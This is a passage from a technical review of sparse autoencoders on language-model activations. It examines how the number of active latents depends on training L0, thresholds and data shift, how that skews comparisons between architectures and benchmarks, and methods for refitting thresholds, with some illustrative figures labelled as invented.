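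This method finds only missed activations, because every generated text is supposed to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues also had to leave out nearly four in five of the latents they sampled, most of which were rare or needed more context than a short snippet provides. They didn't study distribution shift, but a researcher could generate texts in the style of the new data.

Sparse probing also uses labels, and its noise can be as large as the effect of a modest shift. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the same tests five times on one unchanged SAE. In the standard single-latent test, which uses five datasets, two single runs must differ by 0.035 in accuracy for the difference to be reliable. In a newer version with 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 is enough.

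### Training with the wrong count

All these tests are easier to interpret if each latent represents one concept. *Sparse but Wrong* gives evidence that whether each latent does depends on the L0 used in training.

Its smallest toy model has five features at right angles to one another. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to appear with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with a target of 2 learns all five directions exactly. When another SAE starts from this solution but has a target of 1.8, training mixes a piece of feature 0 into each of the latents for features 1 to 4. If feature 0 tends to be absent when the others are present, these latents take on a negative piece of it instead.

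The paper works through a simple case to show why. Only one latent may be active at a time. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs, features 1 and 2 appear together at equal strength on another 40%, and the rest contain neither. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 makes no error when feature 1 appears alone, but it misses feature 2 entirely when both appear. Its squared error on those inputs is 1, which averages to 0.40 over all inputs. A latent that mixes the two features in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4 has an error of about 0.31 when feature 1 appears alone and about 0.08 when both appear, for an average of 0.154. Training for reconstruction therefore favours the mixture.

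A more general proof shows that, for any number of features, slightly mixed directions do better than the correct ones whenever some inputs contain more features than the SAE may activate. By this argument, features can be mixed even if they are uncorrelated, as long as they sometimes occur together. But the trained SAEs in the five-feature model didn't mix uncorrelated features. This may be because the proof leaves out the SAE's offsets, which could absorb the average contribution of a missing feature.

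A larger toy model has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learns the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixes several features. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixes features, but many latents are still correct. The paper's proofs cover only L0 values that are too low, so the evidence that too high an L0 does damage is experimental.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the paper proposes a measure that doesn't need them. It is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions:

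$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)|$$

If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a cosine of 0.2 with a third feature have a cosine of 0.04 with each other. In the toy models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest at about the true L0. It rises steeply as L0 falls below that point but is fairly flat just above it, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at detecting a count that is too low than one that is slightly too high.

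The paper then trains SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B at a range of L0 values and tests them on over 100 sparse-probing tasks. At layer 5, probing works best at an L0 of around 200. A related measure, based on how strongly the decoder directions line up with the model's activations, starts to rise steeply as L0 drops below about the same value. At layer 12, the two measures put the best L0 at 200–250. They agree only roughly, since at layer 5 the related measure is lowest at a higher L0, on a long, shallow stretch of the curve, and the paper takes the bend in the curve as the best L0. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this standard they activate too few latents even on their training data.

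### One threshold for all latents

The right threshold can also differ between latents. *Sparse but Wrong* projects activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs trained at L0s of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000. If a latent represents one rare concept, most of its projections should be close to zero. The projections spread widely at an L0 of 10 or 2,000 and are much closer to zero at 200. At 750, most are closer still, but a separate hump of large projections appears. This may be because some latents become cleaner while others mix more features, in which case 750 would be too low for the first group and too high for the second. The paper presents this as a suspicion based on a histogram.

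JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, do much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 is high. BatchTopK's single threshold falls as L0 rises, since a lower cutoff lets more latents through. JumpReLU's thresholds are much lower on average, but they rise with L0 and become more varied. The paper suggests that training moves each threshold towards the right value for its latent. In the 50-feature model, JumpReLU SAEs had an L0 close to the true value of 11 across a wide range of penalty coefficients.

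Thresholds are hard to compare on their own because a latent fires when $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ exceeds $\theta_i - b_i$, which also depends on the encoder offset $b_i$. JumpReLU's offsets rise with L0, as its thresholds do, so the two increases may partly cancel out. In BatchTopK, offsets can give latents different cutoffs despite the shared threshold, and the paper finds that they vary much more than JumpReLU's. But, as with ReLU, lowering an offset also lowers the latent's value whenever it is active.

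The two types of SAE are also trained differently. In the version of JumpReLU used here, the threshold and the other weights adjust to each other during training, while BatchTopK's threshold receives no gradient. The probing results therefore don't show that replacing a trained BatchTopK SAE's threshold with one per latent would bring the same benefit.

### Moving the threshold after training

Each SAE in the paper's training sweeps learned its own directions at its own L0. Changing the threshold of a trained SAE doesn't change its directions, so it can't make clean latents mix features or separate features that are already mixed. It changes only how often each latent fires correctly or falsely. It also leaves $c_{\text{dec}}$ exactly the same, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ can't be used to choose a new threshold.

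One comparison in the paper comes close to changing only the threshold. For the 50-feature model, the researchers built an SAE with the true directions and varied its L0 without retraining it. At an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for an SAE trained at that L0. The SAE built with the true directions missed features, while the trained SAE had learned directions that mixed features together.

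The best L0 also depends on the training data. If new inputs to the 50-feature model contained every feature twice as often, the true L0 would be 22, and an SAE with the correct directions but only 11 active latents would miss at least half of the features present. Repeating the training sweep on the new data would find the best L0 for newly trained SAEs, but the old SAE could have a different best L0 because its latents may not match the features in the new data.

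## How does this affect comparisons between architectures?

Researchers usually compare SAE architectures with a sparsity–reconstruction curve. They train each architecture at several target L0s, plot each SAE's reconstruction error against its L0, and join the points for each architecture. At a given L0, the architecture with the lower curve reconstructs better. Comparing one SAE of each type isn't enough unless they have the same L0, because extra active latents usually reduce the error in any architecture.

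A lower curve doesn't guarantee better latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still reveal no structure. They also consider it unfair to compare errors between SAEs with different numbers of latents, since having more latents makes a low error easier to reach.

A plot of error against L0 can use either the target L0 or the realised L0. If more latents exceed a fixed threshold on new data, a plot against the target L0 doesn't show the increase, and the resulting drop in error looks like an advantage of the architecture.

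### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a researcher trains a TopK architecture and a BatchTopK architecture on web pages, at three targets each. The BatchTopK SAEs use a fixed threshold at inference. On the test data, their counts come out 25% above target. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Target L0 | TopK: realised L0 | TopK: error | BatchTopK: realised L0 | BatchTopK: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
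| 32 | 32 | 0.262 | 40 | 0.250 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.200 | 80 | 0.190 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.150 | 160 | 0.143 |

Plotted against the target, BatchTopK has about 5% less error at every point. But the SAE with an error of 0.190 has 80 active latents, and its TopK rival has 64. To compare the two architectures at 64, the researcher has to read the BatchTopK curve between its points at 40 and 80. Such curves are often close to straight over short stretches when both axes are logarithmic, so the error between two points is roughly proportional to $L_0^{-a}$. Here

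$$a = \frac{\ln(0.250/0.190)}{\ln(80/40)} \approx 0.40, \qquad E(64) = 0.190 \times \left(\frac{64}{80}\right)^{-0.40} \approx 0.208$$

At 64 active latents, BatchTopK has 4% more error than TopK. It also has more error at 40 latents (0.250 versus 0.240) and at 128 (0.157 versus 0.150). The ranking has reversed at every count that both curves cover.

Gao and colleagues interpolated in the same way in 2024. They wanted to compare activation functions at an L0 of 128, and only their TopK SAEs could hit that number exactly.

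The size of the undeserved credit depends on the exponent $a$. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) proposes an SAE with a trainable activation function and also reports errors for many existing SAEs. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, its figures imply an $a$ between about 0.25 and 0.5 for counts up to 160. A count 25% too high would then lower the error by 5% to 11%. A 13% excess, which Luo and colleagues measured without any change of data, would lower it by 3% to 6%. The credit can be smaller on a large model. By the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs on GPT-4, $a$ is about 0.16 at 131,072 latents and $k = 32$, so 25% more active latents would lower the error by less than 4%.

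### Swapping the activation rule after training

Each point in the invented table comes from a separate training run. A researcher can also trace a curve from a single trained SAE by changing its activation rule and keeping its weights fixed. The two curves can differ, so the error at 64 active latents depends on whether the SAE was trained with 64 or adjusted to 64 after training.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, replaced the activation rule with either TopK at a different $k$ or a fixed threshold, and plotted the reconstruction error against the resulting L0. For an SAE trained with TopK, the error kept falling until L0 was slightly above the training value of $k$, then rose substantially. The language model's predictions degraded less. Gao and colleagues interpret the result as a kind of overfitting to $k$.

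The TopK and threshold curves coincided only at counts below the training L0. Above it, the threshold gave a higher error than TopK with the same average number of latents. Gao and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that latents ranked below $k$ on a token weren't used to reconstruct that token during training, so their values there may be poor. TopK adds the same number of these latents to every token, whereas a lower threshold adds many to some tokens and few to others. If the added error grows faster than the number of added latents, the uneven spread raises the average error more.

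Their remedy was Multi-TopK, which adds a second reconstruction loss to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

The SAE now also has to reconstruct well with $4k$ active latents. This nearly removed the gap between TopK and a threshold, but slightly raised the error at $k$. SAEs trained with ReLU had no such gap. In some cases, training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then reducing the number of active latents with TopK or a threshold worked better than training it with a stronger penalty.

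If a threshold lets through too many latents on new data, a TopK-trained SAE is in the range where thresholds did worse in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments varied the threshold but not the data, so they don't measure how much a data shift hurts performance. They do matter for matching counts, because lowering a TopK-trained SAE's threshold until its L0 exceeds the training value, in order to match a denser SAE, will put it at a disadvantage.

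BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens during training, so the SAE is trained to use more than $k$ latents on some tokens. This might remove the gap, as Multi-TopK did, but Bussmann and colleagues didn't repeat the swap test.

Yin and colleagues provide newer evidence at counts close to the training L0. They replaced the TopK rule of existing SAEs with a smooth approximation of a fixed threshold. Before any further training, the error was within 1–3% of the original's. They then fine-tuned the encoder and decoder of one SAE on Pythia-160M, holding the new activation function fixed. The fine-tuned SAE had an error of 1.29 with 161 active latents, compared with 1.30 for the original TopK SAE with 160. An SAE can therefore switch from TopK to a close approximation of a threshold at its training L0 with almost no increase in error, at least after short fine-tuning.

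They also have a theoretical bound on the squared error added by replacing TopK with a threshold that gives $k$ active latents on average. The added error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{k}$ if the variance of the count between tokens is at most proportional to $k$ and each latent's effect on the error is limited. This is because the count on a typical token differs from $k$ by around $\sqrt{k}$, which is 8 latents when $k$ is 64. The bound compares the two rules at the same average count, so it doesn't cover a threshold that has drifted off target.

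### How published comparisons match their counts

Bussmann and colleagues criticized the original JumpReLU paper, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for comparing SAEs with unequal active-feature counts. That paper had trained SAEs with a range of penalty coefficients and picked those whose counts came closest to the desired level. In their own comparison, Bussmann and colleagues tuned the coefficient for each of three values of $k$, but they left JumpReLU out of their comparison of different widths at an L0 of 32 because they couldn't fix its count.

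On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU and damaged the model's predictions less at all three active-feature counts. On Gemma-2-2B, it again had lower reconstruction error at all three, but damaged predictions less only at 16. The paper lists the coefficients but not the active-feature counts they produced, so readers can't check how closely the counts matched. It also names OpenWebText as the training data but doesn't name a separate test text. If the test text also came from OpenWebText, the comparison doesn't test a change in data, and its ranking might not hold on other data.

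*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a public suite of tests for SAEs that allows a broader comparison. It comes with more than 200 SAEs of seven types, which the team trained on the same data from the Pile, in the same order and in contexts of 1,024 tokens. The benchmark measures L0 on 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, excluding start, end and padding tokens. Every SAE in the suite is therefore tested on different text and shorter contexts than it was trained on, though both collections contain a lot of ordinary web writing.

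The team aimed for six counts of active latents, from 20 to 640, and warns that SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty may miss these targets. The benchmark's L0 is the average number of non-zero latents, so it depends on the activation rule used. According to Yin and colleagues, the released files for TopK SAEs include a fixed threshold, set to the average over tokens of the $k$-th largest pre-activation, and a user can apply either that threshold or exact TopK. Yin and colleagues used exact TopK when they evaluated these SAEs.

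The table below repeats the invented example with real figures. It compares JumpReLU and TopK SAEs from the SAEBench suite on Gemma-2-2B, all with a target L0 of 320. Yin and colleagues report every column except the last, which is interpolated between the TopK SAEs at neighbouring targets.

| Latents | JumpReLU: realised L0 | JumpReLU: error | TopK: error at 320 | TopK: error at JumpReLU's L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
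| 4,096 | 348 | 1.155 | 1.301 | 1.225 |
| 16,384 | 355 | 0.911 | 1.020 | 0.953 |
| 65,536 | 307 | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.893 |

At the two narrower widths, JumpReLU keeps its lead when the counts are equal, but the lead shrinks by half or more. At the largest width, TopK appears better by 0.008 at the shared target, while JumpReLU is better by 0.006 at 307 latents. Each of these gaps is between two single SAEs and is too small to settle which architecture is better.

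A large gap between the target and actual number of active latents doesn't always change how architectures rank. On Pythia-160M, with 65,536 latents and a target of 160 active, the JumpReLU SAE had only 125 active and an error of 1.35, compared with 0.99 for TopK. TopK's curve gives an error of 1.12 at 125 active latents, so the lower count explains more than a third of the difference, but TopK still has the lower error at the same count.

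These departures from the target could arise because JumpReLU training missed the target even on text like the training data, because the count changed on OpenWebText, or both. The tables can't separate the two effects, but measuring the same SAEs on held-out text from the Pile would show how much each contributes.

Karvonen and colleagues advise training several SAEs per method with an L0 between 20 and 200, because many of their scores correlate strongly with L0. They also caution against using one of their charts to compare architectures, since it averages over all SAEs with an L0 from 40 to 200 and the architectures are spread differently within that range. They find clear differences in reconstruction between architectures below an L0 of 100, with BatchTopK best and TopK next. Most of the architectures are close together between 100 and 500, so a modest error in L0 is most likely to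 change their ranking in that range.

### Near-equal counts by retraining

Yin and colleagues make the realised counts nearly equal instead of only plotting them. They start from a finished SAE, replace its activation function with a trainable one, and fine-tune the result with a penalty on the difference between its L0 and the original's. If the count on the test text is then more than 1% off, they correct the target and train again, up to three more times. Most of the resulting SAEs are within 1% of the original's count, and the exceptions are sparser, which puts the new method at a disadvantage.

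Comparisons need this precision when the gains are small. For a TopK SAE with 40 active latents on Pythia-160M, the new activation function lowered the error from 2.08 to 2.05, or by 1.4%. Given how steeply that SAE's error falls as the count rises, a count just 4% higher would have lowered it as much. The gains over ReLU SAEs are far too large to explain this way. The error fell from 3.07 to 2.26 even though the count also fell, from 55 to 53.

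However, SAEs with equal active-feature counts may still have been trained on different text. For Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, both the original and the fine-tuned SAEs were trained on the Pile and tested on OpenWebText. For GPT-2 Small, Yin and colleagues used OpenWebText for both fine-tuning and testing.

| Comparison | Training text | Test text | How the counts were matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
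| Bussmann and colleagues | OpenWebText | None named separately | Tuned penalty coefficients |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The Pile | OpenWebText | Shared targets, which some types miss |
| Yin and colleagues, Pythia and Gemma | The Pile | OpenWebText | Retraining until close on the test text |
| Yin and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | OpenWebText for fine-tuning | OpenWebText | Retraining until close on the test text |

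The error of a TopK SAE with 32 active latents fell by 9.3% on GPT-2 Small, while no TopK SAE with 20 or 40 active latents improved by more than 1.4% on Pythia-160M. Part of the gain on GPT-2 Small may come from extra training on the test collection rather than from changing the activation function. Yin and colleagues could test this with a control that fine-tunes the SAE in the same way while holding its activation function fixed, but they report that control only for Pythia-160M.

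Comparisons between separately published suites are even harder to interpret. In *SAEBench*, the post that announced the benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared its SAEs with the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope and warned that this was "not apples to apples". The two suites differed in training text, number of training tokens and context length. Matching L0 on the test data leaves these differences in place. If one suite's training text is closer to the test text, its dictionary will probably fit better at any L0.

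### Are these differences larger than benchmark noise?

An active-feature count that misses its target can distort comparisons of reconstruction error. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with $k$ of 50 and 100, evaluated them at 28 points during training, and found that mean squared error separated them more clearly and steadily than any other score. A score this stable can reveal a difference of a few percent between architectures, but a count 10–25% off target can produce an error of about the same size.

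Most other scores are noisier. Chanin estimates the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95% level as

$$|\Delta|^* \approx 3.93\,s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation over Chanin's five repeated runs. The multiplier is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, and because both runs in a comparison are noisy.

| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference |
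| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

(Automated interpretability tests whether a language model can predict from a short description when a latent fires. Spurious correlation removal switches off latents to rid a classifier of an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one class harms that class's classifier more than the others.)

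For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself, so noise could easily hide the effect of a moderate difference in L0. Chanin advises against using this score or spurious correlation removal, partly because both can get worse as an SAE trains.

Training also adds noise to these comparisons. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka architecture, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, including ordinary sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best from each starting point.

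Rounding can also hide a difference. Yin and colleagues note that for Gemma-2-2B, the benchmark calculates the added prediction loss at low numerical precision, in steps of 1/64. With 16,384 latents and a target of 320 active, the JumpReLU SAE with 355 active latents and the TopK SAE with 320 both score 0.047, so the tie is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

More runs reduce random noise, but they don't remove the effect of a mismatched count. If one architecture activates 25% more latents on the test text in every run, the mismatch shifts its scores in the same direction each time. Whether that shift helps depends on the metric. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often improves automated interpretability, while a higher L0 improves reconstruction and targeted probe perturbation. An SAE with too many active latents can therefore score better on reconstruction and worse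 on automated interpretability.

### Match the counts, or leave the thresholds alone?

Matching L0 on the test data helps show which architecture learned the better dictionary, because otherwise an architecture can score higher by activating more latents. In synthetic tests, Chanin also matched L0 for a control, tuning the threshold of one SAE with random weights until about 25 latents were active, the same as in the trained SAE it was compared with. This ensured that a difference in score could not come from the count alone.

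But people who use an SAE usually take the threshold that comes with it. Suppose two architectures each have 64 active latents per token on web pages, but on medical notes one has 66 and the other 110. Matching both at 64 would hide the fact that the second has 44 more latents to inspect per token than the first. How much the count changes on new text is a property of the architecture, and a comparison that corrects the count first can't measure it. The correction also needs data from the new setting, which a user may not have.

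Architectures shouldn't be compared on count stability alone, because TopK would always score best, even on text where the count should rise. The best count can differ between texts, so the comparison should cover a range of counts.

The two approaches fit together. Write $E_{\text{old}}(L)$ and $E_{\text{new}}(L)$ for an architecture's error at count $L$ on the training text and the new text. The total change in error is then

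$$E_{\text{new}}(L_{\text{new}}) - E_{\text{old}}(L_{\text{old}}) = \left[E_{\text{new}}(L_{\text{old}}) - E_{\text{old}}(L_{\text{old}})\right] + \left[E_{\text{new}}(L_{\text{new}}) - E_{\text{new}}(L_{\text{old}})\right]$$

The first bracket is the change in error at the old count, and the second is the effect of the change in count. The table below applies this to the invented architectures at a target of 64 and adds invented errors for the training text.

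| | TopK | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 on training text | 64 | 64 |
| Error on training text | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| L0 on new text | 64 | 80 |
| Error on new text | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| Error on new text at 64 latents | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| Total change in error | +0.028 | +0.020 |
| Change at the old count | +0.028 | +0.038 |
| Effect of the change in count | 0 | −0.018 |

BatchTopK looks more robust when its threshold is left unchanged, because its error rises by less. When the architectures are compared at equal numbers of active latents, its error rises by more. The 16 extra latents active under the unchanged threshold offset part of that increase.

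The same reasoning applies to Kissane and colleagues' chat-trained SAE, whose explained variance fell by seven points on the Pile even though 14 more latents were active. Unless those extra latents made the reconstruction worse, the drop would have been larger without them.

### A procedure for reporting both

A comparison can serve both purposes if it reports the following:

1. **The data and the rule.** Name the training text and the test text, the context length for each, the tokens left out, and the activation rule at inference. For a TopK SAE, state whether the evaluation used exact TopK or a stored threshold.
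2. **Three counts for every SAE.** Give the target L0, the realised L0 on held-out training text and the realised L0 on the test text. The gap between the first two is an error in hitting the target, and the gap between the last two comes from the change of data.
3. **Results with nothing adjusted.** Run every SAE on the test text with its original rule and threshold, and report the error next to the count.
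4. **Results at equal counts.** Train each architecture at three or more targets, plot the error against the realised L0 on the test text, and interpolate to several shared counts. Don't extend a curve beyond its last point. If adjusting a threshold is the only way to match the counts, say so, and keep a TopK-trained SAE at or below its training L0.
5. **The noise.** Train each SAE from several random starting points and repeat the noisier evaluations. Report the spread next to the gap between architectures at equal counts.

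Steps 2 and 3 need no extra training, so anyone who publishes a single SAE can do them. Step 4 takes the most work, but researchers who already plot a sparsity–reconstruction curve have trained the SAEs they need and only have to measure active-feature counts on the test text.

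## How can the threshold be refitted to new data?

Recalibration changes an SAE's thresholds but not its encoder or decoder. A few hundred documents are usually enough to bring the average number of active features within a few percent of a chosen target. Choosing the target is harder, because every refitting method makes some quantity the same on old and new data. If that quantity should differ between them, the refit removes a real difference.

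### One threshold from the pooled values

The quantile method for converting a TopK SAE also works on new data:

1. Sample tokens from many documents of the new kind, leaving out the same special tokens as in training.
2. Run the encoder on all $N$ tokens and pool the $M \times N$ pre-activations.
3. Choose a target count $L$ and put the threshold just below the value at rank $L \times N$.
4. Measure L0 on other documents of the same kind.

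With 16,384 latents, 100,000 tokens and a target of 32 active latents per token, the threshold goes just below the 3.2-millionth largest of 1.6 billion values. A fine histogram can replace the full sort, but a small random sample of the values is not enough. *Prox* (2026), a method that speeds up language models by skipping weak feed-forward neurons, fits each threshold on at most 200,000 sampled values. At its sparsest setting it keeps about 23% of the neurons, so some 47,000 of those values lie above the threshold. The SAE in this example keeps only one value in 512, so about 390 values from the same size of sample would lie above its threshold. Sampling error alone would then make the active-latent count uncertain by 5%.

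A JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold for each latent, and replacing them all with a single value would discard the learned differences between them. If the thresholds are positive, dividing each latent's pre-activation by its own threshold puts every cutoff at 1. (Yin and colleagues use a similar rescaling when they fold thresholds into an SAE's weights.) Multiplying every threshold by the pooled quantile of these ratios then refits them all with a single factor.

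This method fixes the average count on the new data. Individual tokens can still have more or fewer active latents, and individual latents can fire more or less often than before. Whether the result is a repair depends on why the count moved, as two of the earlier illustrations show:

- All pre-activations grow by 10%, and the count rises from 32 to 71. Refitting to 32 raises the threshold by 10%, and exactly the original latents are active on every token.
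- Every concept becomes twice as common, and the count rises from 32 to 64. In the model with two well-separated groups, refitting to 32 moves the threshold from 5 to 10, the middle of the correct activations, and removes half of them.

The refitted count is 32 in both cases, so reaching the target is no evidence that the refit was right.

### Rerunning the BatchTopK estimator

For a BatchTopK SAE, a researcher can also rerun Bussmann and colleagues' threshold estimator on shuffled tokens from many new documents, keeping the original $k$.

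Elimadi runs the estimator on held-out batches after training. The threshold is 0.785 for an SAE on a standard GPT-2 Small and 0.741 for one on an adversarially trained version. These are separately trained SAEs, so the 6% difference doesn't measure a shift, but it shows that copying a threshold from one SAE to another is risky. In the illustration with normally distributed pre-activations, a threshold 6% too low would raise the number of active features from 32 to about 53.

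Like the pooled quantile, this method is meant to keep the average count at $k$, but averaging cutoffs can miss that target when batches differ. The pooled quantile avoids this error with the same data. Averaging cutoffs is still useful for measuring how far the threshold moves between two datasets, because applying the same formula to both ensures that the difference isn't caused by a change of method.

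*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* applies the estimator to each latent separately, which works poorly for rare latents. Suppose a latent's values above the batch cutoff follow an exponential distribution. If the latent fires ten times in every batch, its smallest value is close to the cutoff, and the averaged threshold keeps 90% of its activations. If it fires once per batch, its only value is also its smallest, and the averaged threshold keeps 37%. A latent that doesn't fire in any batch has no smallest value to average, and setting its threshold to zero would let through every positive score. The paper's SAEs still came fairly close to their target count, so any such errors were small in total or partly cancelled out.

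### Matching each latent's firing rate

A stricter method gives every latent its old firing rate:

1. Measure each latent's firing rate $r_i$ on the old data.
2. Sort that latent's pre-activations on $N$ new tokens and put its threshold just below the value at rank $r_i \times N$.
3. For latents with too few firings to do this reliably, apply one shared adjustment.

Since the average L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, it also returns to its old value. But after the refit, the firing rates no longer reflect changes in how common a concept is. Suppose a latent responds to French words and fires on 0.1% of tokens in English web pages. On French text it should fire on most tokens, but the refit raises its threshold until only the strongest 0.1% pass. A latent for English legal phrases has nothing to detect in French text, so the refit lowers its threshold until 0.1% of tokens pass, even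 though they are unrelated to those phrases.

Matching firing rates makes more sense when the text stays the same and only the model changes, as in the experiments on pruning and self-training, because the concepts in the text are then equally common before and after. But the changed model may no longer represent some of these concepts, and refitting would then make their latents fire on noise. To check for this, a researcher can run both versions of the model on the same passages, use the tokens where a latent fired in the original model as approximate labels, and see whether the refitted latent fires on the same tokens.

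### Rescaling the inputs

If activations have become longer or shorter, correcting their size may be enough:

1. Measure the typical length of ordinary activations on the old and the new data, and call the ratio of new to old $c$.
2. Divide each new activation by $c$ before the SAE does anything else with it.
3. Multiply the reconstruction by $c$.

Multiplying the thresholds, the encoder offsets and the decoder offset by $c$ has the same effect. This is convenient for SAEs like those of He and colleagues, who fold the training constant into the weights and so leave no separate constant to replace. Rescaling has no effect on Elimadi's SAEs, because they give each token's activation the same length before encoding it.

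Rescaling activations to a fixed typical length sets no target for the count of active features, so the count can still change with the content. The method needs little data because it estimates a single number. However, it can erase a difference in the count if activations are longer because the text contains more concepts per token. If concepts are perpendicular and equally strong, doubling how many are present makes an activation 41% longer. Dividing by 1.41 then weakens every concept by 29%, and some may drop below the threshold.

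Rare, very long activations can ruin the estimate of $c$. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reports counts of such outliers in pairs of base and chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, they were 0.05% of activations in the base version, all at start tokens, and 0.17% in the chat version, where most were at other positions among the first ten. If each outlier were 100 times as long as an ordinary activation (an invented figure), the mean length would be 11% higher in the chat model even if ordinary activations hadn't changed, and dividing by 1.11 would shrink them all unnecessarily. Using the median length instead of the mean avoids this problem.

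Outliers also distort a target for mean L0, as start tokens did in the earlier illustration. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, about 0.22% of activations were outliers, many of them at line breaks. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* removes outliers by the length of the activation vector, not by token type, so it also removes those at line breaks. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) warns that thresholds designed around such massive activations may be highly unstable on unfamiliar data.

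A single constant also can't correct a change in scale that differs between directions. In the model by Gupte and colleagues, each round of self-training adds the same variance in every direction. If two directions start with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, adding a variance of 1 to each raises the standard deviations to 2.24 and 1.12. Dividing both by 1.21, the factor by which overall length grew, leaves the first 8% below its original value and the second 84% above.

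### Using ranks instead of a threshold

A researcher can avoid fitting a threshold by using TopK or BatchTopK at inference, since neither needs calibration data. TopK fixes the number of active features on every token, so it erases differences in that count between simple and complex tokens and between datasets. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and would ideally constrain the average count instead. BatchTopK lets the count vary between tokens in a batch, but if the batch contains only new text, the average is still $k$ regardless of content. Mixing old and new text in a batch lets their counts differ, but the result for a new document then depends on how much old text accompanies it.

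*Prox* gives indirect evidence that a fixed count per token lowers performance. It compares thresholds with a top-$k$ rule at equal average sparsity in two language models, at four levels of sparsity each. The thresholds gave higher task scores in all eight comparisons, by 1.79 points on average. With a threshold for each layer and a target of skipping about 70% to 77% of neurons, the share skipped ranged from about 64% at the 10th percentile of tokens to 81% at the 90th. These neurons are part of the language model itself, and skipping them changes its output, so the gain might not carry over to an SAE.

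Some newer SAEs keep the ranking but vary $k$. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates a text's complexity from its activation with a linear probe, converts the score into a value of $k$, and applies TopK. *SoftSAE* (2026) trains the choice of $k$ together with the rest of the SAE and reports that the number of active latents tracks the complexity of both texts and images. It takes more compute, and training has to manage the change from soft to hard selection. Both designs let complex text have more active latents without a refit. But the part that sets $k$ is also fitted on one body of data, so a distribution shift could make its values of $k$ unsuitable.

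### Controlling firing rates during training

Other methods build control over firing rates into training. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, call theirs bias adaptation. A latent is active when its pre-activation, including its offset $b_i$, is above zero, so lowering the offset has the same effect on selection as raising a threshold. Gradient descent trains the weights for reconstruction but doesn't touch these offsets. Instead, every 50 training steps, the algorithm compares each latent's recent firing rate $\hat{p}_i$ with a target $p$:

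$$b_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(b_i - \gamma_-\, r_i,\; -1) & \text{if } \hat{p}_i > p \\ \min(b_i + \gamma_+\, \bar{r},\; 0) & \text{if } \hat{p}_i < 10^{-6} \\ b_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the latent's largest recent pre-activation (or zero if none was positive), $\bar{r}$ is the average of these maxima over the latents in its group that fired, and $\gamma_-$ and $\gamma_+$ are small step sizes. The target works as a ceiling, so a latent with a target of 1% that fires on 0.2% of tokens keeps its offset. Only a latent that has almost stopped firing gets a higher offset. The lower limit of −1 lets a few latents for very common features stay above their targets.

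Chen and colleagues divide the latents into ten groups, with target activation frequencies falling from 10% to 0.1%, so that some latents can specialise in common features and others in rare ones. These targets don't determine L0. If all 66,000 latents in their SAEs fired at their target rates, about 1,640 would be active on each token on average, whereas the TopK SAEs in the same comparison had 50 to 600. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at the same L0 and learned more consistent features across training runs. Chen and colleagues also prove that a version with a single group recovers the true features under specific assumptions about how the data are generated.

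In this method, the weights can adapt as the offsets change during training. When a latent's offset falls, only its stronger examples still activate it, and later training steps fit its direction to those examples. Refitting after training keeps the direction fixed and changes only which tokens activate the latent. The target rates in this method are also ceilings chosen in advance rather than rates measured on old data.

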